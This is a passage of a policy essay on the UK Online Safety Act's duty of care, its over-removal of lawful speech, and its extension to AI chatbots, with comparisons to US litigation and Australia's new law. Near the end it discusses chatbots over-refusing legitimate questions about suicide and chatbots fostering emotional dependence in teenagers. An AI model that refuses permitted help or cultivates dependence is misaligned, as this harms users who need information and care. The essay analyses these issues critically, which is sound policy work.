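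Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, accepted in *Duty of care* that the duty might keep measures proportionate to evidence of risk. It objected that the duty addresses risk rather than whether platforms decide fairly, and does not guarantee that anyone will track the effects on free expression. In the filter example, a regulator that measured only harm would record 9,500 successes and 500 failures but would not count the 19,800 lawful posts. The group preferred independent self-regulation covering all of a major platform's content decisions, including those unrelated to risk.

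In Index on Censorship's *A Legal Analysis of the Impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2022), Gavin Millar QC advised that the Bill would cause many breaches of Article 10, partly because platforms would apply the rules by algorithm, with no prospect of a decision on the facts of each case. The Bill then still covered lawful content harmful to adults. Index added that the precautionary principle does not suit online speech. Woods and Perrin intended the principle only to guide the choice of harms, but that choice largely determines whose speech is at risk.

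The Free Speech Union, a membership body, told a Commons committee that it is cheapest for a platform facing fines to delete a doubtful post, because keeping it means paying someone to assess it. It noted that platforms had removed posts suggesting that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, a theory that scientists and officials later took more seriously. Although these removals predate the Act and so do not show the effect of a legal duty, they illustrate the danger of including disinformation in a list of harms, as Woods and Perrin do.

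The largest companies can probably afford to have people review posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that using people and AI together to cut users' exposure to hate speech by 80 per cent would cost 7.9 per cent of global revenue across eight languages. For the content that UK law governs, the cost was far below the Act's maximum fine of 10 per cent. But a company that can afford reviewers has little financial reason to restore lawful posts unless the regulator also looks at wrongful removals.

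In *Systemic Duties of Care and Intermediary Liability*, published at Stanford in May 2020, Daphne Keller had some sympathy for the model because a regulator can consider everyone a rule affects, whereas a court usually hears only from the claimant and the platform. She objected that the UK blurred illegal and merely harmful content, and identified a problem that remains even if the duty covers only illegal posts. Many laws protect platforms from liability for posts they do not know about or control. A duty to monitor gives platforms more knowledge and control, which a claimant can use against them in an ordinary lawsuit. In the Estonian case that became Delfi v Estonia, the claimant successfully cited the platform's filter for hateful words as evidence of control. Unless Parliament settles whether monitoring can be used this way, a platform that monitors as the law requires has a further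 reason to delete posts of doubtful legality.

### What Parliament passed, and what followed

The government split the single duty into separate duties on illegal content, content harmful to children and, for the largest services, lawful content harmful to adults. It dropped the duties on lawful content harmful to adults in 2022. The Act lists more than 130 priority offences, according to Lexology's *Online Safety Regulation 2026* (2026), and several categories of content harmful to children. Enforcement of the illegal content duties began in March 2025, and enforcement of the children's duties began on 25 July 2025.

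Defenders can therefore say, as PoliticsHome's *Claims Online Safety Act curbs free speech ring hollow* does, that nothing in the Act requires platforms to remove lawful speech. But a service that must keep certain posts from children has to hide them from everyone whose age it does not know. Most of the evidence so far is of lawful posts being put behind age checks rather than deleted.

Within days of the July deadline, BBC Verify's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* reported restrictions on war coverage and parliamentary debates. Irandoost and Parry describe several of the posts in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, though it showed no bodies, and a speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. X lifted the warning on the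 Gaza video after the BBC contacted it, which suggests that X had made a mistake and that the law did not require the restriction. The Free Speech Union (2025) found that X had also restricted footage of police arresting a protester when adults had no way to start an age check, which in effect removed the post for them.

Big Brother Watch's *Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026) includes an analysis of Reddit that is the most systematic work so far. The civil liberties group found age checks on far more subjects than the law requires, including 1970s punk bands and a complaint about a paper cut. The report also attributes the closure of 300 small community forums, and of a forum for single and separated fathers, to the burden of compliance. In its foreword, Nadine Dorries, who took the Bill through the Commons as culture secretary, writes that the Act appears in some cases to have limited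 free expression. Some of the breadth of the age checks comes from the law itself. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* points out that serious violence against imaginary creatures counts as harmful to children up to the age of 17, although a 15-year-old may watch it in a film.

These are examples of over-removal, but they do not show how common it is. No one has published a count of the lawful posts that platforms have removed or hidden because of the Act rather than under their own rules, or a full count of the forums that closed because of the Act rather than for other reasons. The Act gives users a right to complain to the service and requires services to have particular regard to free expression, but no independent body rules on whether a removed post was lawful. A Lords committee is examining the Act's effects but had not reported by mid-November 2026. UK Parliament's *The Online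 Safety Act* lists Woods and Big Brother Watch among the committee's witnesses that month.

The benefits are also uncertain. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the children's duties began, and called this "concerning". Much of its enforcement had dealt with age checks on pornography sites, so other parts of the Act have been tested less. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) recommends adding depression content to the priority list. Unless Parliament defines that category narrowly, it could include what people write about their own illness.

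### A different law from the one they proposed

Woods and her colleagues reply that Parliament did not adopt their model. In 2021 Carnegie UK said that the draft Bill "works backwards from proxies for harm", starting with categories of content instead of hazards in a platform's design. This pushed companies to choose between leaving a post alone and taking it down. Through the Online Safety Act Network, Woods and Maeve Walsh have since made a similar complaint about Ofcom's codes. A company that takes the measures listed in a code counts as meeting the duty, even if it found other dangers in its own risk assessment. Under Woods and Perrin's harm reduction cycle, the company would have to keep making changes until the harm fell.

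This reply works well for the self-harm feed, where Woods and Perrin's approach would have the regulator examine the personalisation software first. It is a weaker answer to the other complaints. Woods and Perrin had suggested age verification and dropped the size threshold that would have exempted volunteer forums, although a simpler law might have led fewer forums to close out of fear. Their duty would also have covered more lawful speech between adults than the Act does. Carnegie UK objected in 2021 when the government left out disinformation, and it wanted action on abuse that falls short of a crime. The original model would have given companies more alternatives to removal, but it would also have required them to judge a wider range of lawful posts.

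## Does the dispute carry over to AI?

In June 2023, while the Online Safety Bill was still before Parliament, Carnegie UK (2023) argued that the same kind of law should govern AI. It was responding to a White Paper in which the government promised a "pro-innovation" approach, leaving existing regulators to deal with AI risks as they appeared in each industry. Carnegie UK called this "wait and see" policy fundamentally flawed, because AI was spreading so fast that harms would be entrenched before regulators had the evidence to act.

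### The 1974 Act as a baseline

Carnegie UK wanted the government to start from the 1974 Act. An employer's duties under that Act do not depend on the technology it uses, so a company could not escape them by arguing that AI was special. Industries with particular risks could have further rules.

Section 6, which requires suppliers to test what they supply for use at work, was central to this argument. In 2018 the Carnegie team had worked with a peer, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, on a parliamentary question about whether the section applied to AI. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* records that he asked about three uses: software that controls physical things in the workplace, software that designs articles for use there, and software that supports human decisions affecting health and safety. The government answered that section 6 "applies to artificial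 intelligence and machine learning software". It did not address the three uses separately, and it said suppliers must work out for themselves which tests are enough to show that a product is safe. Five years later, Carnegie UK complained that this answer had "languished in obscurity".

The economic argument is again "polluter pays". If the supplier has to test, whoever created the risk bears the cost, and insurers have a reason to insist on testing. But a supplier that chooses its own tests may miss failures it did not anticipate, which is a bigger problem with a machine-learning system than with a metal press. Carnegie UK also asked for an international testing institute independent of the AI companies, which would partly address this problem.

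The 1974 Act's reach beyond work is less clear. Section 3 protects non-employees whom a business may affect, so in principle a chatbot company might owe its users a duty under it. HSE describes its role more narrowly, as covering AI that affects safety in the workplaces it regulates and AI in the machinery and products supplied to them. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI.

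Carnegie UK also recommended ILGRA's version of the precautionary principle, which lets a possibly harmful activity continue under supervision. It compared the alarm over AI to the scares of the 1990s over BSE, genetically modified food and nanotechnology. BSE killed people, while the fears about eating modified crops have largely not come true. The comparison supports having a procedure for acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

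Smith also thinks people overlook how much existing law applies to AI. In *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, a 2024 article for Bird & Bird, he reviewed the parts of the Act that bear on AI and warned about making platforms use inaccurate AI tools. He did not apply his 2018 argument about bars and football grounds to chatbots. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), he still called the Act's foundations defective but set aside the plans to bring AI services under it. Applying his objections to AI products therefore extends his reasoning and is not a position he has taken. Three of his questions matter most: who creates the risk, what kind of harm results, and what lawful speech a duty would suppress.

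### A robot that injures a worker

Suppose the vision software in a warehouse robot mistakes a kneeling worker for a pallet, and the robot crushes her foot. The supplier and the employer both created the risk, the supplier by selling the robot and the employer by putting it to work near people. The harm is a physical injury, and making the robot safer does not suppress anyone's speech.

Smith's objections hardly apply to this case. Section 6 requires the supplier to test the robot, section 2 requires the employer to provide safe equipment and training, and section 3 would protect a visiting lorry driver. The remaining difficulty is an engineering one, because software that learned from examples instead of following written rules can make odd mistakes. Section 6 excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a supplier might argue that such a mistake was one of them. That defence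 should get weaker as these mistakes become well known, and it would be weak for a robot that fails to recognise people in ordinary working positions.

The 2018 question also covered software that advises people. If an AI assistant tells an electrician to isolate a machine's circuits in the wrong order, it produces only words, but the likely injury is electrocution, and nobody has an interest in receiving wrong instructions. Whether a duty of care over an AI system's words raises a free speech problem therefore depends on what the words are for and how they cause harm.

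### A post made with AI

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a government minister taking a bribe and posts it on a social network as satire. Smith points out that under section 55 of the Online Safety Act, content a user makes with an automated tool counts as the user's own. A bot that interacts with other people's posts can also count as a user, unless the platform controls it. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) confirmed that AI-made posts come under the same rules as human ones.

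All of Smith's objections therefore apply. A user creates the risk and the platform hosts the result. The harm might be a lower opinion of politicians, which no occupier has had to prevent. Software may recognise the minister's face but will have more trouble telling whether the picture is a joke, so political satire is among the speech at risk. Woods and Perrin's reply also applies, because a platform that recommends the picture to a million people has done more than store it.

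AI mainly changes how much content there is to review. One person can now make hundreds of versions of a picture in an afternoon, which makes human review less practical and pushes platforms towards automatic filters. AI also complicates the question of intention, which many offences require. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) suggests that intention may be easier to infer behind a bot that follows fixed rules than behind an AI model whose replies are harder to predict.

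Smith's 2024 warning was about those filters. If one of Ofcom's codes recommends an inaccurate tool, the tool's mistakes directly affect users' rights. In November 2023, Ofcom said it lacked the evidence to recommend AI for finding previously unidentified illegal content. By 2026, it was ready to do so for one kind of content. Murray (2026), the minister for online safety, announced in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that he was laying before Parliament a new code recommending that certain services use technology to detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse.

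This is the most defensible place to start, since nobody has a lawful interest in sharing such images and a platform seldom needs to know why someone shared them. But software that classifies new images can mistake a parent's photograph of a child in the bath for abuse. Matching against known images is much less likely to make that mistake. As with the filter for illegal posts, even a low error rate could affect many people.

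### A chatbot that discusses suicide

When a man tells a chatbot that he has been thinking of killing himself, no other user is involved, and the company's own product writes the replies. Smith's objection that the law rarely makes one person answer for another's conduct therefore has little force here. The company chose the model and, as Rei-Anderson (2026) explains in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, can also control the hidden instructions it runs on, how long people may use it and which messages an automatic check will block. In November 2026 Woods told the Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that responsibility should attach to the design of a service because companies control it. She was defending the duty for online platforms, but her argument is stronger for a chatbot.

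The company is only partly responsible. The man may have worked hard to get round its safeguards, and on services where users design characters for others to talk to, a third person may have written the character's personality. Still, the company is much more directly connected to the risk than a theme park is to its visitors' conversations.

Whether the harm is comparable to physical injury is harder to settle. Death is a physical harm, but words lead to it only through the listener's mind, so Smith's distinction between offensive words and a knife in the ribs still has some force. The same reply may comfort one person and push another further into despair. Rei-Anderson adds that a chatbot can do harm without producing anything illegal or harmful in itself. Months of affectionate replies, none of them alarming, might draw a lonely teenager away from his family. The harm would come from the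 accumulation of replies, as it does with the feed that repeats self-harm posts.

A chatbot company is better placed than a platform to foresee harm, because a chatbot can respond to what a particular user has already written, while a platform has to guess how thousands of strangers will react to a post. If the user has described a plan and a date, the company cannot easily say that the danger was unforeseeable. But Rei-Anderson warns that illegal content duties could compromise the privacy of everyone who uses the service if they required companies to monitor individual conversations.

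The lawful speech at risk is mainly answers that users never receive. A company afraid of fines could make its chatbot give a helpline number and end the conversation whenever suicide comes up. That would turn away a novelist, a nurse checking the warning signs, and a widow trying to understand her husband's death. These refusals wouldn't remove anyone's post, but Article 10 protects receiving information as well as imparting it, so the state would still have to justify a law that caused them.

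Deleting a lawful post harms its author but may make other users safer, whereas a chatbot that refuses to talk to a suicidal man may endanger him, particularly if he has told nobody else. Under a duty to take reasonable care of users, some refusals should therefore count as failures of care. Refusals are also easier to measure than wrongful removals. A developer can put the same few hundred legitimate questions to its model before and after a safety change and count how many it declines each time. A regulator would have to ask for those figures, because a company that fears only harmful answers has little reason to publish them.

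This kind of case has already reached a court in the United States. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said he had become deeply attached to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected what the chatbot wrote and users' right to receive it. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said in Garcia v Character Technologies that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including claims about the app's design, but accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights.

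The case left open whether the constitution protects chatbot output. The judge was deciding only whether to dismiss the claims before hearing evidence, and the parties settled in January 2026, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Her approach still shows that a court can examine how a company built a chatbot without first deciding whether each reply was lawful, which is close to what Woods and Perrin wanted for platforms.

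American campaigners and critics have since taken the argument to legislatures. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a duty of care on chatbot companies in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and objects that many simply carry over age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose objects to particular measures more than to a duty of care, which could let companies choose the methods Ambrose prefers.

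### Which chatbots UK law covers

Carnegie UK wrote in 2023 that the government had confirmed the Online Safety Bill covered AI. This proved only partly right. Parliament wrote the Act for services where people encounter other people's content, and Figueiredo (2025) reported that an Ofcom official acknowledged in November 2025 that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area. Ofcom's guidance classifies chatbots by what they can do.

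| What the chatbot does | Position under the Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its output with each other, or join it in a group chat | User-to-user service |
| Lets users build chatbots for other people to use | User-to-user service |
| Searches more than one website or database | Search service |
| Can generate pornographic material | Must have highly effective age checks |
| Talks to one user at a time and does none of these things | Outside the Act |

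Many of a chatbot's replies may fall outside the Act even when the Act covers the service. Winston Taylor points out that the duties on user-to-user services concern content from users, which does not include what the provider's own chatbot generates. But Ofcom treats everything that user-created chatbots produce as user content. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because another user is unlikely to come across a reply in a private chat.

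The gap became a political problem in early 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. Ofcom investigated the social network X, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) quotes Ofcom as saying that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet "are not generally in scope".

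On 16 February the government promised to put chatbot providers under the illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then gave ministers the power to do so by regulations, but they have not yet used it. The culture department (DCMS) opened a consultation on 8 December that runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year, according to its *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and AI tools that act on a user's behalf.

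The new power would deal with Grok's illegal images much better than with the suicidal man's conversation. It covers illegal content and the use of AI to commit crimes, and in English law encouraging suicide is a crime only if it is intentional. A chatbot may give a disastrous reply without anyone having intended to encourage suicide. Rei-Anderson also notes that the Act's risk assessments consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which is the wrong test for a private conversation.

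Woods and Perrin's original duty covered lawful material, but only on services where users communicate with one another, so it also would not have applied to a chatbot that talks to one person. Their principle extends easily enough to such a product, but Parliament would have to define the scope differently.

Smith's complaint about small operators could also apply to AI. The Crime and Policing Act defines an AI service as any internet service capable of generating AI content, even if that is only a tiny part of its content. Read literally, this includes a local shop's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. The regulations could exempt such services or require very little of them, and Smith's experience with volunteer forums is a good reason to settle this in the regulations themselves rather than leave it to Ofcom's discretion.

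### Australia's duty of care

Australia has gone further than the UK. On 25 November 2026 its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which applies to AI chatbots as well as games and apps (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The Act takes effect in a year and excludes low-risk services, such as a café's website (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

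The government had treated the law as part of its AI policy from an early stage. An issues paper published earlier in the year listed generative AI services among those the duty would cover. In a July speech on AI regulation, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese named the design of the duty as part of the government's "ongoing work" on AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care*. The law also has a link to Perrin and Woods, because the Online Safety Act Network, which Woods advises, described their model in its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*.

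The government's September draft required services to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", the phrase Woods and Perrin had taken from the 1974 Act. But it defined a safe environment largely by listing harmful material and conduct. Michael Davis, in a September article for UTS (2026), predicted that the list would lead platforms back to taking content down, and noted that the draft gave adults no protection from harmful design features. Carnegie UK had made much the same complaint about the British draft Bill in 2021.

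In October the lower house added a rule requiring services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and to encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots. The rule extends the list of harmful material and conduct, but it targets how a company designs its product. A chatbot can answer a 15-year-old's questions about suicide without simulating intimacy, so this approach threatens much less lawful speech than a ban on the subject would. Companies will still have to decide how warm a chatbot can be before it simulates intimacy, and a cautious company may make its chatbot less warm than a distressed child needs.

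Opponents of the Australian law made the same objection that Smith and others had made in Britain. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it a "blank check for political censorship", and the American ambassador said that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Their criticism applies better to the provisions on users' posts than to the chatbot rule.

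Unlike Perrin and Woods's proposal, the final law lets individuals and groups sue over breaches of the duty. The government agreed to this, and to raise the maximum fine to 5 per cent of global revenue, in return for the Greens' votes in the Senate. Perrin and Woods dropped individual lawsuits from their proposal because of the cost and overlapping proceedings, which remain problems for chatbots. But proof may be easier, since the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot can start from a record of what the company's own product told the child.
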